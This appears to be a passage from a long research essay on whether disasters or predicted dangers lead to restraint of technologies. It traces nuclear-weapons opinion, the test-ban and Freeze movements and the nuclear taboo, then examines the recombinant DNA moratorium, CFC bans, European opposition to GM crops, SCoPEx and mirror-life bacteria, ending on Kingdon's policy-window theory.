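| Survey | Method | Approve, or justified | Disapprove, or not justified | No opinion, or not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, August 1945 | Face to face | 85% | 10% | 5% |
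| Gallup, July 1990 | Telephone | 53% | 41% | 6% |
| Gallup, July 1995 | Telephone | 59% | 35% | 6% |
| Gallup, July 2005 | Telephone | 57% | 38% | 5% |
| Pew, 2015 | Telephone | 56% | 34% | Not offered as an answer |
| Pew, June 2025 | Online or telephone | 35% | 31% | 33% |

The apparent drop from 56% to 35% between 2015 and 2025 is partly due to a change in the survey. In both years Pew asked whether the bombings were justified, but it offered "not sure" as an answer only in 2025, and a third of people chose it. Among those who gave a definite opinion, 62% called the bombings justified in 2015 and 53% did in 2025. In 1945, 89% of those with an opinion told Gallup they approved of the bombings. Opinion has moved a long way since the war, but the change over the past decade was probably much smaller than the raw 21-point drop. The table has a 45-year gap, so it cannot show when most of the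 change happened.

A person can also think the bombings were right and still wish that nobody had invented the bomb. In late August 1945, 69% of Americans told Gallup that its development was a good thing. By 1998, only 36% thought so and 61% called it a bad thing, although a majority still approved of the bombings in surveys taken before and after that date. In 2005, 80% believed the bombings had saved American lives by shortening the war. Hiroshima had an unusual weakness as a warning shot, because many of the people it might have alarmed were grateful for it.

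Tannenwald suggests that approval of the bombing of Hiroshima may have fallen because of the growing stigma on nuclear weapons. If she is right, Americans became more critical of Hiroshima after they had turned against the bomb, rather than turning against the bomb because Hiroshima had appalled them.

### The scientists' movement and a demonstration at Bikini

Most of the people Hiroshima mobilised were scientists. A British science editor, quoted in Time's *Heads Up*, wrote that it had "shocked the scientists into revolt". When the war ended they could speak publicly, and many called for international control of atomic energy. The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard, M.I.T. Scientists Stress Dangers of Secrecy* (1945) reports a statement from 515 scientists at the two universities who had done war research. They wanted the American government, as the first to make the bomb, to act immediately to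 prevent an arms race.

They had some early success. The United Nations General Assembly's first resolution, passed in January 1946, set up a commission to propose ways of eliminating atomic weapons. That June the United States offered to give up its bombs once an international authority with inspection powers controlled nuclear materials. The Soviet Union wanted the weapons banned first. By the end of the year there was little chance of agreement, and in 1949 Truman lost his remaining interest in international control.

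Public criticism of the bombings grew for a while. Bunk's *Did We Really Need to Drop the Bomb?* describes how the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published the Franck Report in May 1946 and a well-known radio broadcaster publicised it. Albert Einstein condemned the use of the bomb, and the journalist John Hersey published *Hiroshima*, his account of the bombing. Conant urged Stimson to answer the critics. Stimson (1947) defended the decision in *Stimson on the Bomb* by estimating that an invasion of Japan would have caused a million American casualties.

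Conant had wanted the government to use the bomb so that the world would see its devastating effects. But The Harvard Crimson's *Conant Warns of Atom War* reports that he later warned Americans against "dwelling exclusively on the devastating effects of atomic war", though he still supported international control.

In July 1946 the US Navy carried out Operation Crossroads, which was close to the demonstration Franck had wanted, though its purpose was to learn what atomic bombs would do to warships. The National Security Archive says the Navy assembled 96 target vessels at Bikini, an atoll in the Marshall Islands. More than a hundred American and foreign reporters attended, as did official observers from 11 other countries, including the Soviet Union, according to the National WWII Museum's *Operation Crossroads*.

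The first explosion disappointed many of them. Time's *Test for Mankind* describes a Soviet observer who pointed at the cloud, shrugged and said "Not so much". The physicist Karl Compton, Arthur's brother, told New Zealand reporters that some people watching from 23 miles away had seen nothing spectacular, but were more impressed when they entered the lagoon and surveyed the damage. His remarks are in Papers Past, an archive of the country's newspapers. The second explosion, on 25 July, drew a small radio audience. A member of the broadcasting team wrote in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Operation Crossroads* (1946) that the bomb had become "a pretty dead story" by then.

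This gives some support to Oppenheimer's view that people would judge the bomb by what it destroyed. But Bikini was an imperfect trial of Franck's idea. The observers had already read about two ruined cities, and lurid predictions about the test had led them to expect more than they saw. The United States was also using the test to improve its weapons, whereas Franck proposed combining the demonstration with an offer to renounce them.

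### Castle Bravo and the poisoned tuna

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini in the Castle Bravo test. Its planners expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) explains that the bomb went off on a coral reef and spread heavy radioactive fallout over inhabited islands nearby. American forces evacuated 236 Marshall Islanders, but took two days to reach those on two of the worst-affected atolls.

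The fallout also reached a Japanese tuna boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, which was fishing 14 miles outside the area that the US Navy had declared dangerous. One of its 23 crewmen, Matashichi Oishi, gave his account to Nishimoto (1995) for *Radiation exposure at Bikini Atoll*, a history in a Hiroshima newspaper. A yellow light filled the sky, and later a white ash fell like powdery snow and stung his eyes. The radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, suspected an atomic bomb, but Oishi recalled that "we knew next to nothing about Hiroshima and Nagasaki".

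By the time they reached port two weeks later, the men had burns and nausea and were losing their hair. Kuboyama died in September. Nishimoto attributes his death to the radiation, while the National Security Archive says it may have aggravated a liver disease. The Japanese public learned that radioactive rain had fallen on Japan and that their fish might be contaminated. By the end of the year, officials had confirmed that fallout had reached 856 fishing boats, and 486 tons of tuna had gone to waste.

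In May 1954, housewives in Suginami, a district of Tokyo, began a petition to ban hydrogen bombs and carried it in their shopping baskets. By 1955 it had 32 million signatures, about a third of the population, according to the historian Lawrence Wittner (2012) in *How Japan Learned About*. A poll found that only 2% of Japanese people approved of nuclear testing unconditionally. In November 1954, the film studio Toho released *Godzilla*, in which a hydrogen bomb test wakes a monster that attacks Tokyo, and more than nine million people saw it.

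The Marshall Islanders had suffered more from the fallout than anyone in Japan except the crew, but their demands were more limited. In April 1954 they petitioned the United Nations for an end to nuclear tests in their area or, if that was impossible, for better precautions, safety instruction and compensation.

Opposition spread to other countries over the next few years. Jawaharlal Nehru, the Indian prime minister, called for a halt to testing within weeks, but the American Joint Chiefs of Staff rejected the idea because a pause could help the Soviet Union catch up in nuclear technology. Scientists had found strontium-90, a radioactive substance that can cause cancer, in animal bones and milk products. In 1957 the humanitarian physician Albert Schweitzer broadcast appeals against testing, and some protesters began sailing into the test zones. The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy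 (SANE) campaigned in the United States, and the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament did so in Britain.

The Soviet Union stopped testing in 1958, and the United States and Britain followed. President Eisenhower did so reluctantly, complaining that testing was "not evil" but that people had come to believe it was. *The Power of Protest* (Wittner, 2004) quotes this among many remarks by officials who felt pressured by public opinion. The moratorium broke down in 1961, and that October the Soviet Union set off the largest nuclear explosion in history. But in 1963 the three governments signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. President Kennedy had asked Norman Cousins, a founder of SANE, to help persuade the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to agree to it.

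Wittner gives the movement most of the credit for the treaty, and two of Kennedy's advisers support his view. His science adviser said the treaty was mainly due to SANE and another protest group, Women Strike for Peace, and his national security adviser credited "world opinion". Neither man was a campaigner with a reason to exaggerate the movement's influence. But the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had also frightened both governments, and protest alone had not kept the earlier moratorium going. The safest conclusion is that the movement put a test ban on the agenda and the crisis made the two leaders more willing to sign one.

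### Were people afraid of fallout or of war?

If protesters in the 1950s mainly wanted to stop the poisoning of their food, their protests are poor evidence that fear of a future catastrophe can produce a mass movement. Several facts support this interpretation. Large protests began nine years after the bomb was first built, when tests contaminated fish and milk. Tannenwald says that fear of the tests' effects on health and the environment drove the largest protests. The 1963 treaty stopped most of the fallout without limiting the number of weapons, and the movement shrank in the years after it, although she attributes this to activists turning to the Vietnam War.

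Some of the first protesters were also losing money. According to Nishimoto, fishmongers started the Tokyo petition together with the housewives, when customers were afraid to buy tuna. After the accident, the US Navy enlarged its danger zone tenfold, to 570,000 square miles, which closed a large part of the Pacific to Japanese boats. So an economic motive helped start the best-known movement against a future catastrophe.

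But the protesters wanted much more than clean food. The Suginami petition called for a ban on hydrogen bombs, whereas someone worried only about tuna could have asked for the tests to be moved, as the Japanese foreign minister did that October. The leaders of the British campaign mainly argued that nuclear war was immoral. By the mid-1950s, polls in the United States were also beginning to show majorities against using nuclear weapons first, an issue unrelated to fallout.

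People also learned about nuclear war from the accident. At a press conference called to calm the public, Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, admitted that a hydrogen bomb could be made large enough to destroy "any city". The fallout had also shown that a nuclear explosion could harm people far beyond the target. It seems most likely that contaminated food brought people into the movement and that many of them then came to fear nuclear war. Castle Bravo was therefore both a trigger event and a warning shot, although it involved no attack on a city.

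Censorship may also explain the nine-year delay, at least in Japan. The American occupation authorities restricted publishing about the bombings so tightly that the subject was nearly forbidden. Citizens' groups in Hiroshima met from 1946 to commemorate the dead, and in October 1949 residents broke the occupation's rules to hold the first rally that openly demanded the abolition of the bomb. The ignorance of the *Lucky Dragon*'s crew suggests that many Japanese people knew little about the bombings.

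Yet the occupation ended in April 1952, and almost two years passed before the mass movement began. Censorship in Japan also cannot explain why Americans, who could read Hersey, were no quicker to protest. Their government had played down reports of radiation sickness, but they knew that one bomb could destroy a city, and most of them accepted it. Censorship probably delayed the Japanese movement, but something else had to set it off. The petition against hydrogen bombs revived public interest in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The campaigners held their first world conference in Hiroshima in August 1955, ten years after the bombing, and by then the city had become the warning that Conant and Teller had hoped for.

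### The Nuclear Freeze

The next wave of protest began without a new attack or fallout accident. In 1981 and 1982 millions of people demonstrated in Western Europe against NATO's plans to deploy new nuclear missiles there. In the United States, the Nuclear Freeze campaign proposed that both superpowers stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Wittner reports that 70 to 80% of Americans supported this proposal in polls in the 1980s. Tannenwald calls it the largest antinuclear movement in history.

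The Freeze movement arose in response to government policy. Ronald Reagan had opposed every nuclear arms control treaty his predecessors signed, and members of his administration talked about fighting and winning a nuclear war. People could not point to any new victims, unless one counts the reactor accident at Three Mile Island, which involved no weapons. The superpowers had moved their tests underground, so there was also much less fallout to fear. The Freeze is therefore better evidence than the 1950s campaign that people will act on the fear of a future disaster.

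NATO deployed the missiles anyway, and the superpowers never agreed to a freeze. But the protests worried Reagan enough that in October 1983 he told his secretary of state that perhaps he should propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. He did so in a speech the following January. In 1987 he and Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, signed a treaty to remove the intermediate-range missiles from Europe. Gorbachev had often met antinuclear campaigners and followed some of their advice. The treaty also depended on having a Soviet leader who wanted it, so it is hard to say how much the American and European marchers contributed.

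The Freeze grew without a recent warning shot, but everyone who marched in 1982 had heard of Hiroshima, so it isn't evidence that a movement can grow without any warning shot.

### How the nuclear taboo grew

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. One explanation is the nuclear taboo, the widely shared belief that using nuclear weapons first is unacceptable. Tannenwald defines the taboo as this belief, not as the absence of nuclear attacks, which could have other causes. The taboo restrains governments from using nuclear weapons, but not from owning them or even planning for their use.

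She argues that there was no such belief in 1945. Armies might treat the new weapon like the ordinary bombs that had burned Tokyo and Hamburg, as the US Air Force planned to do, or like poison gas, which they had used in the First World War but held back in the Second. American officials were anxious to prevent the comparison with gas, which is one reason they played down the effects of radiation.

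Truman's decisions helped to set the bomb apart from other weapons. On 10 August 1945, after seeing reports and photographs of the damage, he ordered a halt to further atomic bombing and told his cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was "too horrible". The following year he put the weapons under civilian control. In 1948 a United Nations commission grouped atomic bombs with chemical and biological arms as "weapons of mass destruction". The Soviet Union had reason to encourage the stigma because it relied more on its large army and less on nuclear weapons than the United States did. In 1950 a communist-led organisation circulated the Stockholm petition to ban the bomb, and reportedly gathered 500 million signatures.

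The Eisenhower administration tried to reverse this. John Foster Dulles, the Secretary of State, told colleagues in October 1953 that they must "remove the taboo from the use of these weapons". For several years he argued in public that small nuclear weapons were no different in kind from conventional ones, and the army and American allies received large numbers of these nuclear weapons. He failed to persuade people, and by 1957 he had concluded that if the United States used nuclear weapons in a local war, the world would see it as a ruthless military power like Nazi Germany. Each crisis that passed without a nuclear attack, from Korea to the Taiwan Strait, made such an attack harder to justify in the next crisis.

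By the 1970s the taboo was strong enough to affect which weapons the United States produced. The neutron bomb was a small warhead that released more radiation and caused less blast than other nuclear weapons. Opponents feared it would make nuclear war seem more acceptable. Public protest led President Carter to shelve it, although nobody had ever used one.

The political scientist Scott Sagan prefers the term "tradition of non-use" to "taboo", because he thinks governments have held back mainly out of prudence, fearing retaliation or a dangerous precedent. Tannenwald answers that leaders spoke of a taboo and felt bound by it. Her evidence on Eisenhower and Dulles partly fits both views. Neither man thought using a small nuclear weapon was wrong, so they held back out of prudence. But they were responding to other people's moral beliefs, and without those beliefs they would have had less reason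 to hold back.

Another difficulty with her account is that the taboo predates the protest movement that followed Castle Bravo, to which she gives much of the credit. Dulles was already complaining of a taboo five months before that test, and the State Department had wanted to reduce the "moral stigma" on atomic weapons as early as April 1953. The fallout protests could have strengthened the taboo, but the earlier influences were Truman's policies, the United Nations debates, the Soviet campaign and the memory of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

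### Would people have rejected the bomb anyway?

Perhaps the taboo could not have developed without those memories. Von Hippel and Yoshida ask whether an equally strong taboo would have developed if the bomb had not been used in 1945, and answer "Perhaps not". Without Hiroshima, opponents of nuclear weapons would have had to rely on calculations and photographs of test sites. Some government might have tried the weapon in a later war, when it had many more bombs, some a thousand times as powerful. The history of poison gas fits this argument, because armies gave it up only after they had seen what it did to soldiers.

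But Hiroshima also set a precedent for using the bomb, as Szilard had feared in July 1945. The bomb appeared to have ended a terrible war, and the Air Force planned its next campaign accordingly. It was partly luck that Truman was horrified by the results. Tannenwald thinks the taboo might have developed quite differently, or not at all, if Eisenhower had been president first.

People could also have learned what nuclear weapons do in other ways. The superpowers would probably have tested hydrogen bombs even if nobody had attacked a city, and the fallout would have frightened people who had never heard of Hiroshima. Once both sides could destroy each other, their leaders would have had a strong reason to be cautious whatever the public felt. However, Tannenwald dates that stalemate to the 1960s, too late to have restrained anyone in the Korean War.

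The bombings were not enough to turn people against nuclear weapons. Americans approved of them by more than eight to one, the campaign for international control failed within about two years, and the United States went on to build the hydrogen bomb. The bombings also don't seem to have been necessary for the mass movement of the 1950s or the test ban, which owed more to radioactive fish and milk. But the memory of 1945 probably made the Japanese reaction to the contamination stronger, because people already had a name for what had happened to them and spoke of "A-bombed tuna."

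It is harder to rule out that the bombings were necessary for the taboo on using nuclear weapons. The stigma that troubled the State Department in 1953 predated both the mass movement and the nuclear stalemate, and Truman's revulsion came directly from the bombings. The bombings probably helped create the taboo and may have been essential to it, but we can't know whether a president who had never seen photographs of them would have used nuclear weapons in the Korean War.

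The bombings were much less helpful in stopping countries from building nuclear weapons. As Franck's committee had warned, dropping the bomb showed every other government that it worked. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons.

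## Has a technology ever been restrained before it did serious harm?

People have restrained several technologies before they did serious harm. Biologists paused part of genetic engineering in 1974 over a danger that nobody had observed. A few years later the United States restricted aerosol sprays because of a chemical hypothesis, and in the late 1990s European governments stopped approving genetically modified crops that had not been shown to hurt anyone. But most of these restraints were short or narrow, and some cost very little.

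### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Recombinant DNA combines genetic material from different organisms. In 1972 the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues at Stanford joined DNA from a virus that can cause cancer to DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a scientist at Cold Spring Harbor, feared that if such DNA got into living *E. coli*, the bacteria might carry tumour genes into laboratory workers. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Berg held off on further work because he could not be certain that his staff were safe.

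The next year Herbert Boyer described a much easier method, which could combine DNA from any two organisms. Scientists at the conference where he spoke asked the National Academy of Sciences to examine the hazards, and it appointed a committee under Berg. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), a letter to the journal *Science*, the committee asked scientists worldwide to put off two types of experiment. One type would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would have linked DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria.

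The committee admitted that it had hardly any evidence of danger, describing its concern as a matter of "potential rather than demonstrated risk". It also accepted that scientists might have to abandon worthwhile work. Its eleven members included Boyer and Stanley Cohen, another pioneer of the new techniques, so some of those asking for the pause had a good deal to lose from it. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium. It lasted seven months, until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975.

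The conference had 155 participants, 21 of them journalists. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, describes how participants debated a draft statement section by section and voted by show of hands. An overwhelming majority agreed that most of the research could resume if scientists kept the new organisms contained. Cohen voted against the organisers' document. So did James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, who had signed the letter the year before.

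*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended matching precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. For low-risk work, scientists should stop sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth. For the riskiest work, it recommended air locks, and showers at the exit. It also proposed using weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside a laboratory. A few experiments stayed off limits, including any that used DNA from highly dangerous pathogens or genes for toxins.

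In July 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which funded most recombinant DNA research in the United States, issued guidelines that its grant-holders had to follow. It loosened them as evidence accumulated. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, report that after 20 years most of these experiments were unregulated and good high schools were teaching them.

The danger from recombinant DNA research seems to have been very small. Berg's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (2004) reports that scientists had carried out hundreds of millions of experiments with no documented hazard to public health. The moratorium shows that people can act without a warning shot, but it probably didn't prevent a disaster.

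It is also unclear how well the precautions would have worked against a real threat. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that the weakened bacteria were hardier than scientists had believed. She imagines organisms escaping about once a month and precautions that halve the risk. Those precautions would halve the harm from an organism that caused a brief stomach ache, but would delay disaster by only about a month if the organism could destroy civilisation.

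Besides fearing an epidemic, many of the scientists wanted to write the rules themselves before legislators did. On the last night a law professor, Roger Dworkin, explained what might happen to scientists and their institutions if an experiment hurt someone. Grace reports that his talk scared the audience and encouraged them to agree on recommendations the next day. The scientists were also better at seeing the danger in other people's experiments than in their own. Pollack later admitted that he would probably have explained away his worries if his own work had been at stake.

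### Chlorofluorocarbons before and after the ozone hole

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers used in aerosol cans, refrigerators and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs could rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields people from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. They had a chemical argument but no measured loss of ozone. Environmental groups publicised the hypothesis, and in the late 1970s the United States banned most uses of CFCs in aerosols. Some other countries followed.

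This restraint was based only on a prediction, but it was partial. Companies could fill spray cans with other gases or sell pump sprays and roll-on deodorants instead, so consumers gave up almost nothing. CFCs were harder to replace in refrigerators and foam. The chemical industry fought wider limits for about ten years, mostly successfully.

In March 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna promising to cooperate on protecting the ozone layer, but they did not commit to any cuts. Two months later British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning severely every spring. In September 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production of CFCs, and they later tightened the cuts into a phase-out. The world has since eliminated about 98% of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990 levels.

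The discovery of the ozone hole gave scientists a measurement of ozone loss where they had previously had only a prediction. It also gave the public something easy to picture and made the problem urgent for governments that had been content to wait. It was a warning shot even though nobody could identify a particular person the hole had hurt.

The chemical company DuPont, a leading producer of CFCs, changed its position at about the same time. By the mid-1980s it had realised that global limits on CFCs could create a profitable market for substitutes that it was well placed to make. When it then supported the treaty, the opponents lost their most powerful ally. The United States also stood to gain from cutting CFCs even if no other country did. One estimate put the benefit to Americans of acting alone, mainly from preventing deaths from skin cancer, at about $3.5 trillion, against costs of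 $21 billion.

The discovery of the ozone hole and DuPont's change of mind came so close together that we can't tell how much effect either would have had alone. The earlier aerosol ban suggests that a hypothesis is enough to bring about a ban when a substitute is cheap. For the uses that were harder to replace, governments acted only after scientists had measured the hole and there was a prospect of substitutes.

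Campaigners seem to have mattered more to the 1970s bans than to the stricter international rules from 1990. Harrison thinks activism raised the chance of the bans by 5 to 25 percentage points, but the chance of the later rules by only 1 to 10 points. A Friends of the Earth boycott had nevertheless helped turn the British aerosol industry in favour of regulation.

### Modified crops and somebody else's disaster

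Activists in Europe had questioned the safety of genetically modified crops since the 1980s, when most people had never heard of them. Opposition rose between 1996 and 1999, from 46% to 65% of the public in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 51% in Britain.

Two events unrelated to modified crops helped set off opposition to them in Europe. In March 1996, at about the time the crops were arriving there, the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to humans. It had assured people for years that beef was safe, so the admission gave them a reason to distrust official promises about food. Then, in February 1997, the news about Dolly the cloned sheep made biologists' control over living things look unnatural. Opponents were soon calling modified crops "Frankenfoods". Newspapers covered the crops much more often and in a more hostile tone, and Harrison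 thinks the tone did more to change people's minds than the amount of coverage.

It is hard to say how much of the change these events caused, because environmental groups stepped up their campaigns in the same years. But the events help explain why the movement grew so quickly even though modified crops had done no visible harm. The campaign against the crops had no warning shot of its own, as Harrison says, but it benefited from mad cow disease, which was a real disaster with a fatal human form.

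National governments began to ban genetically modified crops that the European Union had approved in 1997. The British supermarket chain Iceland dropped modified ingredients in March 1998, and the other major chains followed within about a year. In June 1999 five governments refused to approve any new modified crops, which created an unofficial moratorium across the Union that lasted until at least 2002. The effects were still visible in 2018, when European farmers grew modified crops on less than 100,000 hectares, while American farmers grew them on more than 70 million.

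Campaigners against genetically modified crops had a few advantages that had little to do with public fear. Each national government could set its own rules, so campaigners needed to persuade only some of them. Sympathetic Green parties were in government in several countries. The crops also made food only slightly cheaper, so shoppers had little reason to defend them. Patients had far more to gain from new drugs, which helps explain why countries that kept modified food off the shelves accepted medicines made with the same techniques, a contrast Berg found paradoxical.

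The campaigners spoke of injustice more than risk. Harrison explains this with a theory of social movements, that people join a protest when they see a wrong, someone to blame for it and a remedy. People don't protest against heavy rain, which has an obvious remedy but isn't an injustice. A small probability of ecological damage is also unlikely to draw protesters, because it is abstract and there is nobody to blame. The American seed company Monsanto, which opponents called "Monsatan", was a much better target. The campaigners could accuse it of forcing an unwanted product on farmers and shoppers for profit, whether or not the food was dangerous.

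Harrison's estimate for this moratorium, 30 to 50 percentage points, is better supported than his others because he studied the case for 70 to 80 hours and surveyed six historians. But it is still a guess about what would have happened in Europe without the protesters, and there is no similar continent to compare Europe with.

### A balloon that never flew

Some scientists think people could cool the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. Harvard researchers planned the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) to study how such particles behave. They scheduled a flight in northern Sweden for 2021 to test the equipment without releasing any particles.

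That February the Saami Council, which represents the Indigenous Saami people, and several Swedish environmental organisations published a letter demanding that Harvard cancel the project. They warned that the technology carried "risks of catastrophic consequences" and that the hope of a technical fix might weaken efforts to cut emissions, a problem known as moral hazard. About a month later Harvard's advisory committee put the flight on hold, and in 2024 the university ended the project without making a flight.

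The flight itself could hardly have harmed the climate, but its opponents feared what the research might lead to. This is an unusually early case of restraint, because they opposed a first step towards a technology that nobody was using. But the news coverage was again mostly about injustice, with Indigenous groups standing up to a rich American university with backing from Bill Gates.

Harrison puts the effect of the protest at 30 to 60 percentage points, his highest range for any cancelled experiment, mainly because the suspension came so soon after the letter. But timing can mislead, as a British experiment called SPICE shows. Its team postponed a test in September 2011, and later the same day a campaign group published an open letter against it, which more than 50 organisations eventually signed. The organisers had expected opposition, but they were also worried because some of the engineers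 had applied for a patent on a related balloon. When they cancelled the test in 2012, the lead scientist gave the patent as the reason. Harrison therefore gives SPICE a lower estimate of 10 to 30 points.

### Mirror-image bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left hand and a right hand. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from "left-handed" amino acids, while most of their key sugars are "right-handed". A mirror bacterium would reverse both. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* explains that enzymes and immune systems recognise molecules largely by their shape, so they might not detect a mirror bacterium or break it down. The viruses and microbes that normally limit bacteria might also fail to control it.

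In December 2024, 38 researchers argued in *Science* that nobody should create mirror organisms without convincing evidence that they would be safe, and they published a 299-page technical report to support their case. Like the biologists of 1974, they were asking their own field to forgo some research, and several of them had previously regarded making a mirror organism as a long-term scientific goal.

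The evidence for the danger is indirect because nobody has ever made a mirror organism. It comes from established biology and from experiments with existing mirror molecules. Some of the same biology also gives grounds for doubt, since a mirror bacterium would find fewer nutrients it could use. British scientific advisers have also pointed out that its reversed structure might make it harder for it to infect ordinary cells, according to *Опасность зеркальной жизни* on the Russian-language site kz24.news.

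The researchers' position has since gained wide support. The synthetic biologist John Glass says that "pretty much everyone agrees" that nobody should create mirror life (Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*). *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reports that some scientists want governments to ban the research or restrict it heavily. The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers issued their own warning in 2026, and specialists met at a conference in Singapore that September to discuss the risks. In October writers were still calling for global rules, screening of orders for synthetic DNA and an agreement not to fund mirror organisms. The restraint has lasted almost two years, but it still depends mainly on persuasion.

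The restraint on mirror life has not yet faced a serious test. In November 2026, Glickstein and colleagues estimated in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that mirror life could be created in 10 to 30 years. Scientists who hold back from something they can't yet do give up less than the members of Berg's committee, who could have done the experiments that week.

Waiting for a warning shot would be a poor strategy for mirror life. Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* summarises a plan from the research organisation RAND, whose analysts expect few reliable early signs of danger. They argue that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. They recommend that the United States work with China and other scientific powers, including its competitors, because a mirror organism from any laboratory could threaten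 everyone.

Researchers could give up mirror organisms and still make mirror molecules. These molecules may make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and the scientists who oppose mirror life want research on them to continue. This makes their request much easier to accept. However, some of these molecules could also be used to build a mirror cell, so useful and apparently harmless work may gradually make such a cell easier to create.

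### Did anyone give up much?

People remember all five cases because somebody held back. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found six examples of private actors restraining themselves in ways that seemed relevant to AI, and calls such cases rare. Self-restraint was more likely when the field was small, well-known scientists supported it and the government looked ready to step in. Asilomar met all three conditions. Like Harrison's collection, this collection leaves out the warnings that everyone ignored, so it cannot show how often early restraint works.

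A more damaging objection is that people may have restrained these technologies because hardly anyone badly wanted them. AI Impacts tries to exclude such cases from its collection, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*. The collection lists three cases that AI Impacts has investigated: geoengineering, nuclear power and challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. It lists CFCs and modified crops only as plausible cases that AI Impacts has not investigated.

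According to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, geoengineering could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth of that, and challenge trials might have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by more than a month. But most of these benefits would have gone to the world at large. A vaccine company could not have earned much more by selling its doses two months earlier, and no government could charge other countries for a cooler climate. AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt that people in its cases strongly resisted temptation.

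The people who decide can also have an incentive to refuse. An ethics board gets the blame if a trial kills a volunteer, but little credit if it saves thousands of lives. The reluctance to run challenge trials also arose after earlier harm. Opponents of these trials often cite the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades.

Maas warns in his survey for Verfassungsblog that the causes of restraint are easy to get wrong. When a government drops a technology because of its risks, people later tend to assume that the technology would never have worked. In other cases the cause was cost, bureaucratic infighting or a mistake. England went without mechanised sawmills for centuries because people wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Someone who knew only that the sawmills were missing might easily have concluded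 that protests by sawyers had kept them out.

The recombinant DNA moratorium holds up best against these objections. The committee put its reasons in writing at the time, and scientists stopped experiments that they could do and wanted to do. They also wanted to avoid regulation, but there would have been little to regulate if nobody had feared the organisms. The moratorium is good evidence that fear of an unobserved danger can stop valuable research, at least for several months in a small field. Berg doubted that the same approach would work on later disputes, which often involved money or deep moral disagreement.

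The aerosol ban also still counts as an example, and it shows that people may restrict a technology on the strength of a hypothesis when the sacrifice is small. SCoPEx is a weaker example. Protest probably stopped the flight, but the protesters were opposing a university research team, and universities are more sensitive to public criticism than companies that have already invested billions.

Genetically modified crops are the best answer to the objection about incentives. Worldwide sales of modified seed rose from about $75 million in 1995 to $2.3 billion in 1999, and the companies that sold it lobbied hard to keep the European market open. They failed, and Europe still plants very little modified seed. But the movement that defeated them drew on anger at companies and distrust of regulators after mad cow disease, so its success is poor evidence that fear of a future catastrophe can stop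 a technology.

None of the five cases combines a catastrophe that was only predicted, a powerful industry that wanted to continue and a restraint that lasted for years. Mirror-image bacteria might one day come closest, but only if somebody can make them, has a strong reason to and still decides not to. Maas finds that restraint came more easily when a technology took a long time to develop and offered no profitable products along the way. Mirror bacteria are a long way off, but companies could sell mirror-image drugs well before anyone can build a mirror cell.

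## When does a disaster lead to restraint, and when does it not?

Larger disasters do not reliably lead to more restraint. The accident at Three Mile Island did no measurable harm to anyone's health, yet American regulators rewrote many of their rules because of it. Covid-19 killed millions of people and may have begun in a laboratory, but for several years governments did little to restrict dangerous experiments on viruses. Much of the difference comes from what people had prepared before the event and who stood to gain from it afterwards.

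### Three streams and a window

John Kingdon's 1984 theory of policy windows grew out of an unflattering account of how organisations make decisions. In 1972, Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen argued that problems, people and solutions often exist separately in an organisation and meet unpredictably. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) quotes their description of "solutions looking for issues to which they might be an answer".

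Kingdon divided policymaking into three streams. The problem stream contains the issues that compete for policymakers' attention. The policy stream contains proposals that officials, academics and campaigners have worked out, often long before anyone asked for them. The political stream covers the public mood, pressure from interest groups and who is in office.

A disaster acts first on the problem stream, by making something hard to ignore. If the politics are favourable, a policy window opens, and people with a proposal can persuade politicians that it addresses the problem people are talking about. Kingdon called these people policy entrepreneurs, because they invest time, energy and money in getting an idea adopted. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe the work of these entrepreneurs as "coupling" the streams.

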